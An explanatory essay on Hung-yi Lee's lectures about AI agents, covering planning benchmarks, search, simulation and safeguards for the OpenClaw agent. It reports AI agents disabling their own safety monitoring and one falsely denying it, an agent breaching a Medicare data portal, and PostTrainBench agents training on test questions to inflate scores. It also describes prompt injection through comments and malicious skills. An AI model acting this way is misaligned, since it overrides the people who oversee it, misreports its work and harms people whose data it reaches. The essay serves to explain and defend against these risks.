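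GPT-4 produced passing plans for 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests when it had to gather the information itself, and the four other models produced none. Supplying the information in advance raised GPT-4's score only to 4.4%. In that easier setting, its plans met 81% of the individual common-sense requirements, but only 15% of the plans met all of them. Some of the agents' mistakes were basic, such as using the same flight number for the outward and return journeys, or continuing to search with a wrong date after getting no results.

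Lee then presents a much better result from *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The model turns the request into a list of constraints and then into code. A program called a solver, rather than the model, produces the itinerary by searching systematically for a combination that satisfies every constraint. This method passed 93.9% of the test requests, while o1-preview on its own passed 10% even with the information supplied. If no trip fits, the solver identifies which constraints conflict, and the model can suggest a change such as a larger budget. The solver's guarantee covers only the constraints in the code, so the itinerary can still fail to meet a wish that the model leaves out or mistranslates. The method also suits problems that someone can state precisely in advance, which is rarely possible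 with an unpredictable website.

### Where planning stands in 2026

The scores above are out of date, as the newest model in them dates from September 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, when Lee gave his lecture on planning, the longest time horizon was about an hour.

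Lee asks whether language models can plan. In practice they clearly can, at least for software, because an agent can hardly finish a day's work without organising many steps and recovering when some of them fail. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks in which an agent can run its code and see what breaks. PlanBench requires a complete plan with no chance to try anything, so the two kinds of test can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

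*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) still describes language models as brittle on planning benchmarks, though the studies it cites are from 2024 and 2025. Its own analysis uses a benchmark of eight planning tasks and finds evidence of two distinct planning abilities, which is a reason not to treat a score on one puzzle as a measure of planning in general. Travel tests have also become broader. TravelBench, introduced in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), includes conversations in which the agent must draw out a user's unstated preferences, and requests that the agent should recognise it can't fulfil with its tools.

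### Searching through possible actions

Lee next discusses ways to make agents plan better. One is to try several actions, see what each leads to, and continue from there. The possibilities form a tree that grows quickly. Five options at each of five steps give 3,125 paths. To limit the search, Lee suggests asking the model at each point whether there is still a chance of success, and abandoning the branch if the answer is no.

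His source is the tree search of Koh and colleagues. Their program keeps a list of web pages it has reached and repeatedly takes the most promising one. A model rates the page 1 for success, 0.5 for progress towards it or 0 for failure, and the program averages 20 such ratings into a score. The agent then proposes up to five actions, and the program tries each one and adds the resulting pages to the list. If a branch turns out badly, the program backtracks by resetting the website and repeating the actions that led to an earlier page. It stops after examining 20 pages, or sooner if one scores high enough, and returns to the best page it has found.

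This raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. Better judgment would have helped further, since on a sample of 200 tasks, replacing the model's scores with the benchmark's own record of success raised the search's success rate from 37.0% to 43.5%. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) still includes tree search among its templates for building agents.

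Lee objects that some actions can't be undone. An agent might order a pizza as part of its search, then decide that a boxed lunch would have been better, but the restaurant is already making the pizza. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and avoided it in their experiments only because they could reset their copies of the websites. They suggest training a classifier to block irreversible actions during the search. That would prevent the unwanted pizza, but an agent whose task is to order one would still have to decide when to stop searching and place the order.

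### Simulating an action first

Lee's answer is to run the search in a simulation. This requires a world model, which predicts the result of an action before the agent takes it. In Go, the rules serve as the world model because they determine exactly what the board looks like after a move. The internet has no such rules, so Lee asks whether the language model itself could serve as the world model.

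Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an agent called WebDreamer on this idea. At each step, a model proposes several actions and discards those that seem irrelevant. For each remaining action, it describes in words how the page would change, for example that clicking "Electronics" would open a list of product categories. A model scores the imagined results on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. In symbols, the agent chooses

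a = argmax score(sim(o, a)),

where o is the current page, sim(o, a) is the predicted result of action a, and argmax means the action with the highest score. Only then does the agent click anything. It looks at the real page that appears and starts again.

The table gives success rates in percent with GPT-4o. The last two columns are for tests on real websites, where tree search was not feasible because the researchers couldn't reset the sites.

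| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting to each page | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search | 26.2 | – | – |
| WebDreamer | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |

Simulation achieved much of the gain from tree search in far less time. On the classified-advertisement tasks, an agent averaged 68 seconds when simply reacting, 184 with WebDreamer and 749 with tree search. The gains on real websites come from small tests, however. On Mind2Web-Live, WebDreamer completed only five more of the 104 tasks than the reactive agent. Gu and colleagues also checked whether the agent benefited only from a second look at its options. Scoring the actions without simulating their results helped a little, but much less than the full method.

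WebDreamer worked best when it simulated only one step ahead. With two or three steps, the model's simulations included actions that the predicted page wouldn't offer, and every option started to look plausible. Looking one step ahead is enough to predict that clicking "Place order" will submit the order, but it helps less when an early choice causes trouble several pages later. The scores also measure progress towards the task, and the benchmarks don't count the irreversible mistakes the agent avoided. The evidence therefore supports simulation as a way of choosing better actions, but its value as a safeguard in cases like Lee's pizza example remains largely untested.

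Training can improve the predictions. Gu and colleagues trained a much smaller model on 3.1 million examples of web actions and their results, and it did nearly as well as GPT-4o in the same role. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) applies a similar idea to TravelPlanner, training an agent to predict the effects of its own choices. In one example, choosing a $474 flight leaves $1,226 of a $1,700 budget.

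### Thinking instead of acting

Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 already consider alternatives before they answer. Lee calls this a "little theatre in the head" (腦內小劇場) and places it between an agent's observation and its action. This reasoning can go on too long. He gave DeepSeek-R1 the simple blocks puzzle described above and asked only for the next step. His slide omits about 1,500 characters of the model's reasoning before its answer, which was to lift the blue block off the orange one.

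Lee ends with *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of this problem in 4,018 attempts by 19 models to fix real software problems. Some agents kept writing longer plans without carrying them out. Others issued a string of actions that depended on one another without waiting to see whether the first had worked, or gave up because they predicted failure, without testing the prediction. A language model rated each attempt from 0 to 10 for how far the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback from the computer. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models, and models with higher scores tended to fix fewer problems.

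This is a correlation, and a difficult problem could cause both long deliberation and failure. The study's figures also show that more reasoning can help. With its reasoning effort set high, o1 solved 29.1% of the problems for $1,400, compared with 21.0% for $400 on the low setting. Running the low setting twice and keeping whichever attempt had the lower overthinking score solved 27.3% for $800. The researchers use "overthinking" to mean failing to check ideas against the world, and how much checking an agent can do depends on the action. An agent can easily rerun a failing test, so it makes sense to try a fix soon, but to think longer before ordering a pizza.

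## What can go wrong when an agent acts on its own, and Lee's safeguards

Checking ideas against the world helps an agent only if its tools return correct information. In March 2025 Lee tested how a model handles false tool output by replacing the reading of 32 degrees Celsius in his Kaohsiung weather example. When the tool returned 100 degrees, GPT-4o mini gave 100 degrees as the forecast. When the tool returned 10,000, the model repeated the figure but added that it was clearly unreasonable and might be a tool error.

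An air temperature of 100 degrees is as impossible in Kaohsiung as one of 10,000, so the model showed some judgement, but its threshold for doubting a reading was far too high. Lee shows only one answer for each reading, and another run might have gone differently, so the test illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Lee concludes that an agent shouldn't trust its tools completely. He also cites a 2024 case in which Google's AI search summary recommended putting glue on pizza.

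### What persuades a model

Lee then asks which outside information most easily convinces a model, and answers with three studies from 2024. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and Olympic records. Each model answered first from its own knowledge and then with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one. When the models had first answered correctly and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31% of the time.

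A model was less likely to accept the document's answer when it was more confident in its own. For every 10-point rise in the probability it had given its own answer, its chance of accepting the document's answer fell by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. A model was also less likely to accept an answer that was further from the truth. In one example, a model put the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine at 20 mg (the reference answer was 30). It changed its answer to 45 when the document gave 45, but stayed at 20 when the document gave 300.

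This fits the temperature test. It also means that models tend to catch the implausible errors, which do the least harm. Few people would act on a dose of 300 mg, but 45 mg looks reasonable. Models don't reliably catch absurd values either. In one of the researchers' examples, the model accepted an Olympic time ten times too long.

In the second study, *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models two short passages at once, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. They chose questions for which only one of the passages led to the right answer. For example, for a question about Bermuda's sport at the Winter Olympics, the Wikipedia passage mentioned a cross-country skier and the AI-written one mentioned skeleton. On one set of questions, GPT-4 got 91% right when the AI-written passage was correct, but only 18% when the Wikipedia passage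 was correct. It had answered all the questions in that second group correctly when given the Wikipedia passage alone.

Lee sums this up on his slide as a tendency to believe fellow AIs. The experiments point to a duller explanation. The AI-written passages resembled the questions more closely, and they were complete, whereas the retrieval system had cut the Wikipedia passages off at about 100 words. Tan and colleagues measured the preference as

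(g − r) / (g + r),

where g and r are the shares of answers that match the generated and the retrieved passage. A value of 1 means that the model always follows the generated one. For GPT-3.5, the figure fell from 0.75 to 0.48 when the researchers cut off the AI-written passages in the same way. Agreement with the model's existing beliefs wasn't the main cause, because the preference persisted when the model's own answer differed from both passages. Lee's version may still be partly right, since most of the models were biased more strongly towards their own writing than towards other models'.

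In the third study, from Lee's own group, Cheng-Han Chiang and Lee found that models tended to favor the more recently dated of two articles. The stated source, which a careful reader would check first, made no difference. Claude 3 also agreed more with one of two web pages that had identical content but looked different. Preferring recent pages is sensible for prices or the weather, but whoever publishes a page chooses its date and layout, so both are easy to fake.

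Lee adds that correct sources do not guarantee a correct answer. His example is a wrong answer from ChatGPT Search, though he notes that the same question no longer caused the error by the time of the lecture. The general problem remained, as Druga's research agent showed. *Retrieved but Not Read* (October 2026) investigates why models with search fail to use evidence available to them.

In all these cases, the harm is a wrong answer, and Lee's slides from 2024 and 2025 mostly deal with such errors. His May 2024 lecture on the safety of language models covers false statements, bias and the detection of AI-written text, and its outline also lists that models can be scammed. In March 2025 he pointed out that an agent can't take back a pizza order, but he raised this as a difficulty for search. His March 2026 slides give advice on restricting what an agent can do.

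### An agent with the run of a computer

In his lecture on OpenClaw at National Taiwan University on 6 March 2026, Lee attributed the program's power to exec, its tool for running any text command. His example was `rm -rf *`, which deletes everything in the current folder without asking for confirmation. He then asked why an agent would suddenly run such a command.

One reason is prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that the agent will read. Lee's agent Xiao Jin runs a YouTube channel and reads the comments, and any viewer can put a command in a comment. The model receives its owner's request and the viewer's comment in one text, and has to infer from the wording and markers which to obey. The false temperature reached GPT-4o mini in much the same way, but here an attacker chooses the words, and an agent with exec can do more than give a wrong answer. The page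 for Lee's National Taiwan University course lists defence against malicious instructions as the first homework, set on the day of the OpenClaw lecture.

Attackers can also reach an agent through skills, which are instruction files that an owner installs by putting them in the right folder. People exchange skills on a site called ClawHub. Lee cites an audit by the security company Koi, which examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. That figure is a share of the skills available, so it doesn't measure a user's chance of having installed a malicious one. BestHub's *Understanding OpenClaw*, a third-party summary of the lecture, gives the example of a skill that instructs the agent to download a password-protected archive and run its contents. A malicious skill is harder to recognise than a malicious comment because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions.

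Agents can also fail without being attacked. When a user asks an agent to remember something, the model may promise to do so and then write nothing to its memory files. Lee warns that the promise alone has no effect. This is a nuisance if the user mentioned a birthday, but more serious if the user gave a safety rule and now believes it is in force.

OpenClaw also works when nobody is there. At fixed intervals, a function called the heartbeat sends the model a standard prompt to read a file of tasks and carry them out, or to reply that nothing needs attention. The tasks can be routine, such as checking email, but Lee notes that they can also be as vague as "move towards your goal". A vague task leaves the model to choose its own actions while its owner may be asleep.

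Lee's example of an accident is the deletion of the Meta employee's emails, described earlier. He says that only a thin line separates AI that does things from AI that makes trouble (「AI 做事」跟「AI 搞事」只是一線之隔).

### Written rules

Lee's first defence is to write a rule into the agent's long-term memory file, MEMORY.md. For Xiao Jin, the rule is to read YouTube comments but not do what they say. Lee adds that this depends on the model's ability to follow instructions and may not be reliable.

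A public test in 2026 went better than that caution suggests. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data elsewhere in response to an email. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts.

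If the attempts had been independent and equally good, this would put the success rate below about 1 in 2,000 with 95% confidence. But many of the senders probably tried similar tricks, and an owner has to worry about the best attacker, who may not have taken part. The rule was also easier to write for this test than for everyday use, because the assistant could treat every instruction in an email as forbidden. A useful assistant has to act on some of them, such as a colleague's request to move a meeting. Still, the test is good evidence that a strong model with clear rules can resist ordinary attempts, and it would be a mistake to dismiss written rules because weaker models ignored them.

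Where the owner puts the rule also matters. In Lee's diagrams of compression, the software summarises the conversation but keeps the system prompt, which includes MEMORY.md. A rule in that file should therefore survive a long session that might erase a rule typed into the chat. However, the agent can edit MEMORY.md, and a summary can add instructions as well as lose them. Willison also describes a 2026 report in which OpenAI said that some of its models in training had written prompt injections into their own summaries. A rule about comments or emails would not have covered those injections, because they came from the model.

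### A check without intelligence

The second defence is in OpenClaw itself. Before running a command, the program can check whether a configuration file allows it. Lee values this check because it has no intelligence, and so makes no exceptions (沒有智慧，所以也沒有例外). Even if a clever comment leads the model to write `rm -rf *`, the comment can't affect the check, which only compares commands with a list.

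This is the best of Lee's arguments about safety, but it holds only for the commands on the list, and there are many ways to delete a file. Lee's own agent wrote a script to check its speech recordings and then ran it with a single command. A script that deletes files could have an equally harmless name, and a check that looks only at the command would let it through. A short list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones, but it makes exec much less useful.

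BestHub describes a version of the check in which a person must approve each use of a tool. The check then depends on the owner's judgment, which makes exceptions possible again. Someone who has approved many harmless commands may not read the next one carefully. If the heartbeat starts a task at 3 a.m. while the owner is asleep, the program has to wait for approval, which is safe but defeats the purpose of an agent that works overnight.

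The agent must also be unable to change the check. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that can run any command on a computer can also edit the configuration file that turns the check on or off, unless the owner has blocked its access to that file.

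### A clean computer and separate accounts

On his closing slide, Lee describes agents as having great power but immature ideas. He compares them to students and interns, who also make mistakes, and recommends giving them a safe environment where any mistake can be repaired. He advises owners to install the agent on a new or freshly formatted computer and not to give it their usual accounts and passwords.

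Unlike the previous two measures, this one doesn't depend on anyone predicting what the agent will do. If a malicious skill wipes the disk, the owner loses only the little that was stored on that computer. The measure would also have prevented the email accident, since an agent without access to the real inbox can't delete anything from it. But without access, the agent also can't tidy the inbox or handle calendars, bank accounts and most other things people want an assistant for. In practice, owners will grant more access as they come to trust the agent, and each grant removes some of the protection. A middle course is to give the agent a copy of the data, or permission to read and draft but not to send or delete.

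A clean computer also protects only its owner. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Giving an agent its own laptop and email address doesn't protect the people whose data is in such a portal. Limits on which sites the agent can reach matter more for them, and Lee's slide doesn't mention such limits.

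### Reviewing and teaching

Lee's remaining advice is to check what the agent did and to teach it, including by giving it safety guidelines. His later slides for National Taiwan University, *Self Improving* (May 2026), show how thorough the checking has to be. They describe PostTrainBench, a test in which agents have to train a language model further. Some agents downloaded the test questions and trained the model on them. Others fetched a model that someone else had already trained, or called another company's model for help. Such shortcuts can produce excellent scores, so a reviewer who looks only at the result would praise the agent. The evidence is in the steps, such as a code comment about repeating the data many times to overfit, which means fitting the training examples too closely.

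The reviewer also can't rely on the agent's own account, because in one of the two monitoring cases the agent falsely denied what it had done. The owner therefore needs a log that other software writes and the agent can't alter. A review can also come too late. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only in September, three months after it happened, and a review can't restore a deleted email that has no backup. Reviewing works best together with the clean computer, which keeps the damage small enough to repair.

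The comparison with an intern is weakest on teaching, because an intern would remember deleting the wrong files, while an agent keeps only the lessons written in its own files. The owner should therefore open those files and confirm that the lesson is there. In April 2026, Lee also added a warning to his National Taiwan University slides that blaming an agent too much may do harm, citing interpretability research on emotions in language models.

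Guidelines taught to an agent are still written rules, and they fail in the same ways as other rules. Teaching can make accidents rarer. The fixed check and the clean computer limit the damage when teaching fails, so an owner with time for only some of Lee's measures should start with those two.

### Deciding what to hand over

In a lecture on 13 March 2026 about what agents mean for academic research, Lee distinguishes three roles for AI: a tool that carries out one command at a time, a collaborator that completes a task with a person, and an agent that completes a task alone. He writes that today a person usually has to decide which role AI plays.

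His examples show people drawing that line in different places. The AI conference AAAI officially used AI in its 2026 reviewing, but only to comment on papers, not to score them. At Agents4Science, an experimental conference, AI both wrote and reviewed the papers. The conference accepted fewer than 20% of them, and several of the human authors complained that the models lacked creativity and struggled to go beyond the templates they had received. Lee tells students to think about what research and reviewing are for. He ends by saying that, while agents are just emerging, what you want to do matters more than what you know how to do (「想做」什麼比「會做」什麼更重要).

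This is persuasive advice on choosing a project, since an agent can now supply skills that a student lacks. It is harder to reconcile with his advice to check the agent's work, because someone who doesn't know how to do the work will struggle to tell whether the agent did it properly. For example, only someone who knows how models are trained would notice that an agent had trained on the test questions, or understand why that matters.

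By October 2026 Lee sounded more confident about delegation. In Newtalk's *出一張嘴就完工、還會自訂KPI…揭密AI代理人最強實用現場* (2026), he says that everyone will soon have an agent. He explains that people used to have to tell computers how to do something, but now they give an agent the goal and the expected result. The agent can even set its own performance targets and check whether it has met them, and people can hand it some tasks that they couldn't do themselves. The article ends with a warning from unnamed experts and scholars, not from Lee, that AI can never bear responsibility, so a human must make the final decision.
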